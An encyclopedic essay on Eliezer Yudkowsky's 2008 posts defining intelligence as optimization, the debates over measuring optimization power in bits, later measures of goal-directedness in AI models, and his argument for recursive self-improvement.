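# Yudkowsky's "Belief in Intelligence" and "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion"

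## What it means to believe that something is intelligent

The American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Belief in Intelligence* and *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* as blog posts in 2008. In both essays, he treats intelligence as the ability to bring about outcomes that one prefers and that would hardly ever occur by chance. In the first, he asks what a person who believes that a chess player is highly intelligent should expect to see. In the second, he applies the same idea to the history of life on Earth and argues that an AI able to redesign itself would break with that history.

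Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the New York Times has called him "AI's prophet of doom". Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote several hundred posts, known as "the Sequences", for the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong. Both essays appeared on Overcoming Bias, which he shared with the economist Robin Hanson.

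*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* came out on 23 June 2008 as *Optimization and the Singularity*. "Singularity" was a common word for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to foresee. The essay had its present title by 2013, when MIRI published a collection of posts by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. *Belief in Intelligence* followed on 25 October 2008. In March 2015 MIRI released *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook of around 340 of Yudkowsky's posts arranged in six books. There, *Belief in Intelligence* has a reworded opening sentence and begins a sequence titled "Fragile Purposes", and the older essay comes two chapters later.

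### Small targets in a large space

Yudkowsky explains optimization with the example of a car that serves its owner's wish to travel. He writes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that if the car's parts, or all its atoms, were jumbled at random, the result would almost certainly not be a vehicle, not even a cart on wheels. In a companion post, *Optimization* (2008), he roughly estimates how unlikely a vehicle would be. A Toyota Corolla contains on the order of 10²⁹ atoms, and someone who tried one random arrangement of them in every Planck interval, an almost unimaginably short unit of time, would wait many ages of the universe for a wheeled wagon. Even among vehicles that run, most possible versions are worse than the Corolla. If only the air conditioner's parts were shuffled, nearly every arrangement would give a car that still drives but no longer cools the air.

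A search space is the set of all possible outcomes or designs, which in this example is all the ways to arrange the atoms. A preference ordering ranks those outcomes from worse to better, without measuring how much better one is than another. An optimization process is anything that reliably produces outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering and are unlikely to arise by chance. The process is inventing when it searches through designs and planning when it searches through possible futures, as a chess player does when looking for a winning move among the legal ones.

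"Chance" here means a random draw from the search space. Yudkowsky claims only that cars would be extremely rare among random arrangements of the same atoms, not that they are rare on a planet with car factories. When he presents this to popular audiences, someone usually asks whether creationists make the same argument when they say that shaking a box of atoms will never produce a rabbit. He agrees that it won't, but replies that creationists overlook natural selection, which keeps useful mutations and discards the rest, and so can build a rabbit over a few billion years.

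Yudkowsky's standard examples of optimization processes are minds and natural selection, though he calls the label an approximation for both, because neither humans nor evolution rank outcomes with perfect consistency. An optimized thing doesn't have to be the best possible one. The search space contains faster and safer cars than the Corolla, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target to get a working car. Yudkowsky elsewhere expresses the size of such targets in bits.

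### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

*Belief in Intelligence* opens with Yudkowsky's belief that Garry Kasparov, world chess champion from 1985 to 2000, is a better player than "Mr. G", an imaginary grandmaster with no prospect of becoming champion. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess Kasparov's next move, he can only choose the best move he can find, and he would make the same guess for Mr. G. His belief about Kasparov therefore seems to predict nothing, and he wonders whether it is anything more than ignorance.

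Yudkowsky argues that believing Kasparov is the better player means predicting how the game will end. Every possible final position is a win for Kasparov, a win for Mr. G or a draw, with a resignation counted as a loss. The better a person thinks Kasparov is compared with Mr. G, the more probability she puts on the positions that Kasparov wins. Suppose one spectator gives Kasparov a 50 percent chance of winning and another gives him 80 percent. They might make the same guess at every move and still disagree about Kasparov, and a series of games could show which of them was closer to the truth. The prediction is vague, since each class contains an enormous number of positions, but results can still count against it. One defeat would be weak evidence against the 80 percent forecast, and a long run of defeats would be strong evidence.

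All of this depends on knowing what Kasparov wants. If he had agreed to throw the game, his skill would make a win for Mr. G more likely.

In Yudkowsky's next example, a local friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next intersection, let alone the whole route, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive at the airport. He would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of town and every turn were different.

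This is an unusual way to make a prediction. One ordinary method is to start from a system's present state and work forward step by step, as one might with the planets. Another is to use a formula that skips the steps. If a coin starts out heads and someone flips it over every minute, we know it will show heads again after a hundred minutes without imagining each flip. But that formula also gives the right face at minute 37, while Yudkowsky can predict where his friend's trip will end but not the turns along the way. He doesn't even need to know where the trip begins. A commenter on the post objected that astronomers can skip the steps too, by describing a planet's orbit with a few numbers and then correcting for the pull of other bodies. The commenter is right about astronomy, but the contrast still holds because the astronomers' method gives the planet's position at any moment along the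 way.

The passenger does have to know that the driver wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there if he wants to, and knows the city well enough. Yudkowsky describes this last condition as a relation between the driver and the city, not a fact about the driver alone. The passenger can know that the relation holds without knowing any of the streets.

Observers often have to infer the goal as well. Hanson pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that an observer with enough freedom in choosing the preferences can explain any behavior as optimizing something. If the friend drives into a lake, for example, the observer can say that he wanted to be there. Yudkowsky replied that attributing preferences is useful only when it makes some outcomes more surprising than others before they happen. This is often possible because the goals of people and of natural selection stay the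 same for much longer than it takes to make a few observations. A passenger who has seen his friend reach three destinations therefore has good reason to expect him to reach a fourth.

### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

The first commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we know a pinball will end up in the hole even though we can't calculate its path off all the bumpers, but we don't conclude from this that gravity is intelligent.

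The best reply in the thread is that the pinball's final position can be derived from its individual steps. A simplified pinball machine is a set of tubes with junctions where the ball may fall left or right. Someone who knows the probability of each fall, and knows that every tube leads down, can prove that the ball reaches the bottom without thinking about where it is "trying" to go. The same method fails for Kasparov. In an earlier post, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that picks its chess moves at random, using his own probabilities for what Kasparov would play. At each turn, the machine's move is exactly as uncertain to him as Kasparov's. But the machine will sometimes make a dreadful move that Kasparov would never make, and it will play much worse than he does. So an observer can assign the same probabilities to the next move of both players and should still make very different forecasts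 for their games, because the observer knows that Kasparov picks his moves for their effect on the result.

The ball and the driver also respond differently to interference. If someone raises the hole or puts a barrier around it, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. Water does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. But if a road on the way to the airport is closed, the driver takes another one.

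A commenter on the 2012 rerun raised a related objection, that no one can predict a single fair coin toss but anyone can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads, and presumably the coin is not intelligent. The definition of optimization excludes this case because it requires the predicted outcome to be one that chance would rarely produce. About 96 percent of all possible sequences of 100 tosses contain between 40 and 60 heads, so a result in that range does not qualify. The commenter also concluded that the unpredictability of the steps is irrelevant, and he seems to be right about that. The moves of a chess opponent who plays at random are also hard to predict, and one can still forecast with confidence that he will lose.

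The thermostat is a harder case. Another commenter wrote that if you set one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Unlike the pinball, the thermostat compensates for disturbances, and without it the room would seldom stay at 20°C through a winter. The commenter thought this made Yudkowsky's examples no longer mysterious, because people and thermostats are both control systems, which keep adjusting what they do until they reach a target. In any control system, he argued, the result stays the same while the actions vary, and a person can recognize the system from outside by this pattern without knowing how it works.

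That explains well why the airport prediction works, though another commenter protested that Yudkowsky had just made the same point. But reaching a predictable end by unpredictable steps is not enough for intelligence. By the definition above, a thermostat is a weak optimization process (though the commenter himself denied that it optimizes anything), and nobody would call it intelligent. It has only one way to respond, to one measurement, so if someone holds a candle under its sensor, the heating stays off while the room freezes.

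### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky addressed this in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, published on 28 October 2008, three days after the Kasparov essay. The title is his definition of intelligence, and it means steering outcomes in many fields while using few resources.

Yudkowsky approaches the question through things that are dangerous without being intelligent. A large asteroid on course for Earth could do terrible damage, but if astronomers discover it early enough, a can of black paint may deflect it as well as a nuclear weapon, since a small change to its path adds up over the years. The asteroid will not correct its course afterwards, and no replacement will follow from the asteroid belt. A tiger, by contrast, chases a person who runs and waits under the tree if he climbs one. It pursues its goal despite a range of countermeasures, much as a driver does when a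 road is closed. But it can handle only the kinds of countermeasures that tigers evolved to meet, so it has no defense against someone who comes back with an armored tank or a piece of poisoned meat.

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build what the other builds. A human who watches both can work out what each is doing and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. On this account, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, is limited in the same way as the bee and the beaver. Within chess, it optimized better than perhaps the strongest player who had ever lived. But if the rules had let Kasparov use any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen the kick or done anything about it.

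Generality comes in degrees. No-free-lunch theorems imply that no mind can do well in every possible universe, and most possible universes are formless. Humans, too, are better at some tasks than others. For example, Yudkowsky says they throw spears better than they write programs. They stand out because they learn whole new fields by observation, about as readily as a beaver might learn to chew an unfamiliar kind of wood.

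Natural selection is the reason for the word "efficient". It works across many domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, and a gene can spread through its effects on chemistry, anatomy or behavior. But it works by running millions of real experiments, in which organisms live and die. Yudkowsky repeats the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can reach some results in an hour that evolution would not reach in a billion years. The student thinks about the problem in general terms and so rules out large parts of the search space at once, rather than imagining the same millions of trials at high speed. Yudkowsky even puts evolution's intelligence at zero, which is an exaggeration if intelligence means results relative to the resources used, since evolution does get results.

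The word also separates intelligence from resources, since a general with more troops may defeat a better general. Yudkowsky accepts that when opponents are equally intelligent, the one with more resources will usually win. He suggests using "optimization power" to describe how much effect someone has on the world, without adjusting for their resources. People have disputed how to adjust for resources when measuring intelligence, and whether dividing by them makes sense.

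Legg and Hutter (2007) also tried to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, they condensed experts' informal definitions into a formula that scores an agent by the reward it can expect in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. Like Yudkowsky, they emphasize success across many fields, but their agent receives its goal from outside, as a reward signal. Their formula also ignores how much computation the agent uses, so the highest score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent of Hutter's that no real computer could run. Yudkowsky's definition counts every resource that a mind uses.

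### Smarter than the observer

In the chess and airport examples, the observer knows less than the person he is watching. *Vingean Agency*, a 2022 post by Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, focuses on this difference. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who had discussed how hard it is to predict someone smarter than oneself.

Demski imagines that Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob expects her to pursue her goals at least as well as he could with the best plan he can think of. He cannot say which plan she will choose, so he can narrow down his expectations only by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. He doesn't need to track her beliefs separately. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left.

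If Bob becomes smarter than Alice and can calculate what she will do, her goals no longer help him predict it, and the kind of agency that Demski describes disappears. In Demski's example, someone who understands how ants find food in a kitchen can explain each of their movements, although it is usually easier to assume that the ants will find the food somehow. Demski suggests that Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power may be one way to make this notion of agency precise.

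An agent's intelligence doesn't depend on the observer being less intelligent. If somebody could compute Kasparov's every move in advance, Kasparov would still beat Mr. G just as often. A commenter on *Vingean Agency* compared this to a balloon, which would still rise even if a physicist could track every molecule and had no need for the concept of density. Demski replied that he was interested in a different problem, which is that the standard theory of rational choice describes an agent as though the theorist could foresee all its decisions. He thinks this may be why the theory connects so poorly with optimization.

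Another commenter noted that Bob's assumption can fail even when Alice is far more intelligent than he is, because he may have evidence that she lacks. This is the passenger's third condition again. A brilliant driver who has not heard that a bridge is closed may still miss the flight, and a passenger who has should not defer to him.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky returned to the definition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares the word to "engine". A rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both count as engines because they turn another form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of predicting and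 steering counts as intelligent, whatever it is made of.

The driver's knowledge of the city now falls under prediction, and his planning under steering. The two are separated because one can grade predictions without knowing what the predictor wants, though the scoring rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 80 percent likely, and her score is the probability she gave to what actually happened. If she reports 80 percent honestly, her average score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she claims to be certain of rain, her average is 0.8, so she has an incentive to exaggerate. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes that incentive. It also gives the same total whether she treats the color of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Good predictors who start from the same information will therefore tend to agree.

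Agents can be equally good at steering and want opposite results, like two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter, and conclude that more training tends to correct an AI's predictions but does not by itself point the AI at goals that people would endorse. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider*, a reader's review, reports that they define superintelligence in the same terms, as a mind much better than any human at nearly every problem of steering or prediction.

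Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to counting both understanding and acting as intelligence, because they are separate capacities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict travel times but cannot clear the traffic. The reviewer argues that if intelligence includes steering by definition, every intelligent system becomes an agent that reshapes the world, and the book has assumed what it needed to prove.

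This goes too far as a complaint about the definition. The supplement itself notes that the stock market predicts share prices very well within a narrow field and that Stockfish, a chess program, steers only a chessboard, so a system can evidently do one kind of work without much of the other. The more serious disagreement is over whether prediction and steering can stay separate as prediction improves. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't, because predicting the physical world well sometimes requires designing experiments, running them and changing plans when the equipment turns out to be too weak, all of which is steering. Reason answers that a system unable to run experiments will make worse predictions, and that a weather model that could run them would still not control the weather. The reviewer also describes language models as prediction without steering. That was a reasonable description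 of a program that only completes text, but it does not fit the agents that developers now build from the same models, which plan and carry out long software tasks.

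## Measuring optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky explained how to measure the size of a target in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post of 27 October 2008, two days after the Kasparov essay. The measure needs the preference ordering of the agent or process, and a baseline, meaning the probabilities the outcomes would have if no optimization were taking place. One adds up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum:

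optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since each additional bit means the target is half as large. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who reordered the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and an agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. An outcome with a one-in-a-million probability of being matched or beaten by chance scores log₂(1,000,000), about 19.9 bits. Ties lower the score. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), which builds on Yudkowsky's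 measure, includes the example of someone who flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because four of the eight sequences contain at least two heads.

The same calculation works for the drive to the airport, using invented numbers. If the car passes ten junctions and can leave each in three directions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. Suppose 50 of them reach the airport in time and the driver doesn't care which he takes. Any of the 50 then scores log₂(59,049/50), or about 10.2 bits. If he instead wants to arrive as early as possible and finds the single fastest route, he scores log₂(59,049), or about 15.8 bits. The same fastest route can therefore score 10.2 or 15.8 bits, depending on what the driver wants.

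Yudkowsky also imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Someone who forces it into the right position without knowing how it is set exerts one bit of optimization, the same amount as making a fair coin land heads.

### Bits as evidence of an optimizer

The score also measures surprise, or how improbable such a good result would be if nothing were steering toward it. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. If the friend turned at random on three separate trips, the chance of arriving in time on all three would be about one in 1.6 billion, which corresponds to 30.6 bits.

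Hanson's worry about freely chosen preferences applies here too, since someone could claim that a mind wanted one particular sequence of 30 coin flips and credit it with 30 bits. This time Yudkowsky answers by counting the length of the explanation. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens by more bits than the statement takes. Describing a wish for a particular sequence of coin flips takes as many bits as describing the sequence, so it saves nothing. "He wants to be at the airport on time" is short and saves bits on every trip. There must also be no simpler description. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it does is simpler than saying that it wants to.

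A commenter argued that we can't judge from the score alone whether an optimizer is present. We have to compare how probable the actual result is with an optimizer and without one, and the score covers only the case without one. It also counts all the better results that didn't happen along with the one that did. Suppose we knew that any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, and the bits are best thought of as one part of the comparison.

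Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems. He treats the measure as a standard for judging practical methods, as statisticians do with ideal Bayesian reasoning, which also can't be carried out in full. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (29 October 2008), he says that an operational test of intelligence would be nice to have, but that his own definition essentially gives up on one.

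### Rare results that are easy to get

In the comments on that second post, a reader named Toby asked about two tasks for a program. One is to output ten million identical bits, and the other is to output ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two sequences solve the first task, all zeros and all ones, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. The song scores less because far more sequences make a pleasant song, even though writing music is hard and a few lines of code solve the first task.

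Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see at once that a short program solves it, and overlook the work of inventing that program. A mind that could only try random sequences and learn whether each was right would indeed find the identical bits harder. He therefore wants to treat impressiveness as a more complicated notion, built from optimization power and facts about how humans search. Deep Blue's programmers, for instance, did their optimizing once, when they wrote the program, while the program had to optimize every game separately.

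Another commenter pointed out that the reply depends on a tester that reports only right or wrong. If the tester graded each attempt, the solver could change one bit at a time and keep the improvements, and the first task would again be far easier than the song.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 Less Wrong post, compared two tasks that have the same score. One is subtraction, which is finding the y that makes x + y = z, given x and z. The other is Boolean satisfiability, which is finding the true and false values that make a long logical formula true. If each answer has 300 binary digits and only one answer is right, both tasks score 300 bits. Any computer can subtract, but nobody knows a method that solves every large satisfiability problem quickly, and a machine that had one would be far more capable than one that could only subtract.

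Yudkowsky's reply also covers this case. But if the bits measure how rare the result is, not how hard it was to find, then "power" is a misleading name for anyone comparing minds. A later commenter on the original post suggested keeping "power" for someone's effect on the world and using "effort" for the amount of searching it took.

### Accounting for resources

Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power, in bits, by the resources used. Hanson objected that simply dividing makes little sense. He recommended using a production function, as economists do, to describe a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. One can then ask how much the output would rise if one input rose slightly.

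Yudkowsky largely conceded the objection to dividing optimization power by resources. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per step, but the second is probably much better designed. A comparison with random search supports him. A 40-bit result turns up about once in a trillion random tries, and doubling the number of tries adds only about one bit, while the second mind gets 40 more bits from twice as many steps. He called the division "handwaving", a way of reminding people to pay attention to resources.

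But Yudkowsky didn't think production functions solved the problem. They work best with interchangeable inputs and outputs, and a second copy of a computer file adds almost nothing to the value of the first. Economists compare unlike things through market prices, but people set those prices, and a society with foolish investors will set them badly. An observer also can't use the prices inside an economy to measure how intelligent the whole economy is. The same difficulty arises inside a single mind. If an AI would trade one unit of memory for two units of processing, an observer can't tell whether memory is really worth twice as much or the AI wastes processing.

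Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds have no ranking. This is enough to rank human engineers above natural selection, his main example, because he says engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products far superior to anything in biology. But a partial ordering doesn't measure how far above they rank, and it can't rank two minds that never have comparable resources.

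The discussion of the 2012 post included another way to account for resources. Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the measure, complained that an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, would get the highest possible score. Someone replied that the score applies to a whole system in a particular situation. An AI that will be destroyed in a year, and is still searching when the year ends, has achieved nothing and scores zero. This accounts for deadlines, but the score no longer describes the algorithm alone, since the same algorithm would do better on a faster computer.

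### Choosing the baseline

The 10.2 bits in the airport example came from assuming that a driver who wasn't optimizing would turn at random. One could just as well compare the friend with an ordinary taxi driver who arrives in time on nine trips out of ten. The friend's success then scores −log₂(0.9), or 0.15 bits. Compared with a parked car, which has zero chance of arriving, the friend's score is infinite.

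Demski raised a deeper problem in a 2023 post on meaning and agency. The natural source for the baseline is the observer's own beliefs. The passenger thinks of each turn as random, but he expects the car to arrive in time whichever way it turns, because he believes that his friend is driving it there. To get the baseline, he must forget that the friend is an agent and keep everything else he knows. Demski suspects that any exact procedure for this would have to include an "agency detector", since one must identify the agent before one can selectively forget it. In his view, the measure is useful for checking a claim that something is an agent once the claim has been made, but not for finding agents.

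Altair accepts that the measurement depends on which baseline one chooses. If we launch a rocket from another planet to bring samples back to Earth, we can compare its arrival with a random position in the space between the planets, or with a random path that uses the same amount of fuel. The second comparison attributes less optimization power to the rocket. He writes that the more one assumes about a system, the less surprising its success will be.

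Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, another 2023 post, found this unacceptable, because an observer who knew everything would never be surprised and so would never see an optimizer. A defender of the measure replied that the observer should ask how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, not how surprised he actually is. This answers the readers' objection but doesn't solve Demski's problem, since someone still has to say what the world would be like without the optimizer. One can replace a chess program's chosen moves with random legal ones, but for natural selection or a large company it is hard to say even what should be replaced.

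### Small gains and large ones

A preference ordering only ranks outcomes, so a high score can go with a trivial gain. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and notes that such an AI is nothing to fear. A commenter defended the measure by attributing the small gain to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are within one percent of the best, a single bit gets an agent nearly all the benefit, and a hundred more bits cannot add much.

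The trouble is worse when an agent has to choose between gambles. The agent then needs a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, so that it can weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. The scores have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every score or multiplying every score by 5 leaves the agent's choices the same, which is why Yudkowsky didn't simply measure intelligence by the utility an agent achieves.

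*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to use utilities anyway. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the baseline's average utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening can ruin the score, because nearly all of the average then comes from avoiding that catastrophe.

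Later in 2023 Matt MacDermott and colleagues showed why such attempts are likely to disappoint. They wrote down six requirements for a measure that compares an action's results with the baseline:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number should make no difference.
- Adding a constant to all of them should make no difference either.
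- An action that leaves the average utility where it was should score zero.
- A higher average utility should mean a higher score.
- The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its parts, weighted by their probabilities.

Only expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities, meets all six requirements, though each sounds reasonable on its own. The baseline must be set to zero, and the unit is a matter of choice. The last requirement makes the score an average of numbers attached to the outcomes, and the fifth makes these averages rank all gambles just as expected utility does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the original utilities with a different zero and unit. So a measure that meets all six requirements adds little to the utility function.

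Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the requirements. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the most important failure with three outcomes that are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the outcome worth 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another action is an even gamble between the outcomes worth 0 and 4. Those outcomes score 0 bits and log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher even though its expected utility is 2, which is less than both the certain 3 and the baseline's expected utility of 2.33.

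To avoid this, they drop the averaging requirement and adopt a suggestion by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. The score is the size of the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would do at least as well as the action did. Size is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the example, the smallest change that raises expected utility to 3 shifts the probabilities from one third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a change of 0.14 bits. The gamble now ranks below the other action, because it does worse than the baseline and so gets a negative score, about −0.02, for the change needed to bring it back up.

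This version also has an odd result, since an action that guarantees the single best outcome gets an infinite score when the baseline allows other outcomes. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would avoid this and would again give the reliable airport driver 10.2 bits.

Altair disagrees that measuring optimization requires utilities. He thinks optimization is just a system's state moving up an ordering, and that utilities belong to the narrower idea of an agent, which needs them to choose between uncertain outcomes. In natural selection, for example, mutations occur and some organisms die, but nothing makes such a choice. He would compare an earlier state with a later one and report the difference in bits.

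If one accepts this, the example with 0, 3 and 4 misuses the measure. Averaging the bits treats them as utilities, so the best outcome counts as 2.7 times as good as the second best, which the ordering gives no reason to believe. But the AI systems that people worry about do choose between gambles, and we cannot judge from an ordering alone whether they choose well. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post, notes that orderings also provide no way to add up the states a system passes through over time, so one must pick a single state, such as the worst or the middle one. It suggests Altair's bits as a possible solution.

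### Measuring goal-directedness in AI models

Researchers who study whether AI systems pursue goals have kept parts of this approach. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) look at what an agent does instead of how rare its result is. They compare two predictions of its actions. One assumes the agent chooses at random. The other assumes it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the second prediction does, on a logarithmic scale, using the degree of competence that fits best. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.28 bits if it heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time, and 1 bit if it always does. It also scores 1 bit if it always runs away from the cheese, since that behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

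The airport driver who always takes one of the 50 good routes also scores 10.2 bits on the new measure, because the calculations give the same result when outcomes are simply good or bad. The new measure uses utilities, but changing their unit or zero point doesn't affect it. It also compares an optimizer with chance directly, as Yudkowsky's commenter had wanted. But the researcher still has to draw Demski's circle by specifying which variables are the agent's decisions.

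*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. It keeps the random baseline but does not measure in bits. Suppose a model must build the tallest two-block tower it can, and can find the blocks' heights only by taking noisy measurements. Choosing blocks at random would give a 15 cm tower on average, and the model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm. If it builds one of 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. This is expected utility with the random baseline set to 0 and the unit chosen so that full use of the model's abilities scores 1, the form that the six requirements allow. Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1.

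Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such number can be objective. A mouse that goes for the cheese, for example, might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also argue that the calculations become intractable once two agents respond to each other, as when one mouse has to work out whether another is bluffing. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Their argument generalizes the objection about baselines, but it doesn't imply that every model fits equally well.

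Other researchers now look inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small grids and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went toward the key. They also recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves from its internal activity. They argue that behavior alone isn't enough to judge whether a model is goal-directed, because a model can fail through lack of ability or behave well in pursuit of another goal.

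Some research on power still uses bits, but not to measure optimization power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes "empowerment", the amount of influence, in bits, that an agent's actions can have on future states. Unlike optimization power, empowerment requires no preference ordering. Success has a separate measure, the probability that the agent would reach each of many possible goals if it tried.

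There is still no agreed mathematical definition of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, lists this as an open problem and suggests measuring an AI system's time horizon in the meantime. The time horizon is the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the system completes about half the time, and researchers can observe it without deciding what the system's goals are.

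## The argument for recursive self-improvement and Hanson's reply

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself, which could do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

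Yudkowsky gives his own reasons for expecting an explosion in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. His argument has four premises:

1. Until now, the products of optimization have accumulated while the optimizer, first natural selection and then the human brain, has hardly changed.
2. The few changes that did reach the optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing and science, each opened a faster period of history.
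3. An AI that understands and rewrites its own design would have no fixed part that does the optimizing.
4. Each further improvement would not cost so much more than the one before that the process stalls.

He concludes that nobody should forecast the effects of such an AI by extending a graph of past growth over time.

### The protected meta level

Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, the things being optimized, from the meta level, the process that optimizes them. Before humans, the object level included cats and butterflies, and the meta level was natural selection. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it. Each adaptation can make others possible, but cats do not improve natural selection itself. Yudkowsky compares natural selection to a protected interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which cannot alter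 it.

A cat also learns during its life, but its knowledge dies with it. Humans pass on their skills through language and writing, so their inventions accumulate, and they design things far faster than evolution does. But people still have the same brain structures as the first farmers. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, could not rewrite his own brain to follow it.

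The exceptions in biology are cells, DNA and sex. Sex lets a child inherit a different useful mutation from each parent, whereas without it a single lineage would have to acquire both by chance. Yudkowsky says any smart programmer would think of such tricks within ten minutes. He thinks they made a large difference because natural selection began by accident and was extremely inefficient. Writing and science improved human thinking in a similar way, but they depend on the brain that uses them, so telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little.

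An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would break this pattern. The machine code, and later the laws of physics, would still limit what it could do, but neither would do the optimizing.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), MIRI's collection of the two men's posts, includes a comment in which Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a wheelbarrow. A laborer pushing it at a constant one meter per second moves it ten meters in ten seconds. If its speed in meters per second instead always equals its distance from the start in meters, it is 22 kilometers from the start ten seconds after it passes the one-meter mark. Someone who had only watched the laborer would have predicted that it would move another ten meters in that time.

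This is why Yudkowsky wants to plot optimized output against optimization power put in, rather than against time. While the optimizer stays the same, elapsed time is a fair substitute for the amount of optimization done, so either graph works. Once the product is a better optimizer, each round has more input than the last. The relation between input and output may stay the same, but the graph over time looks completely different.

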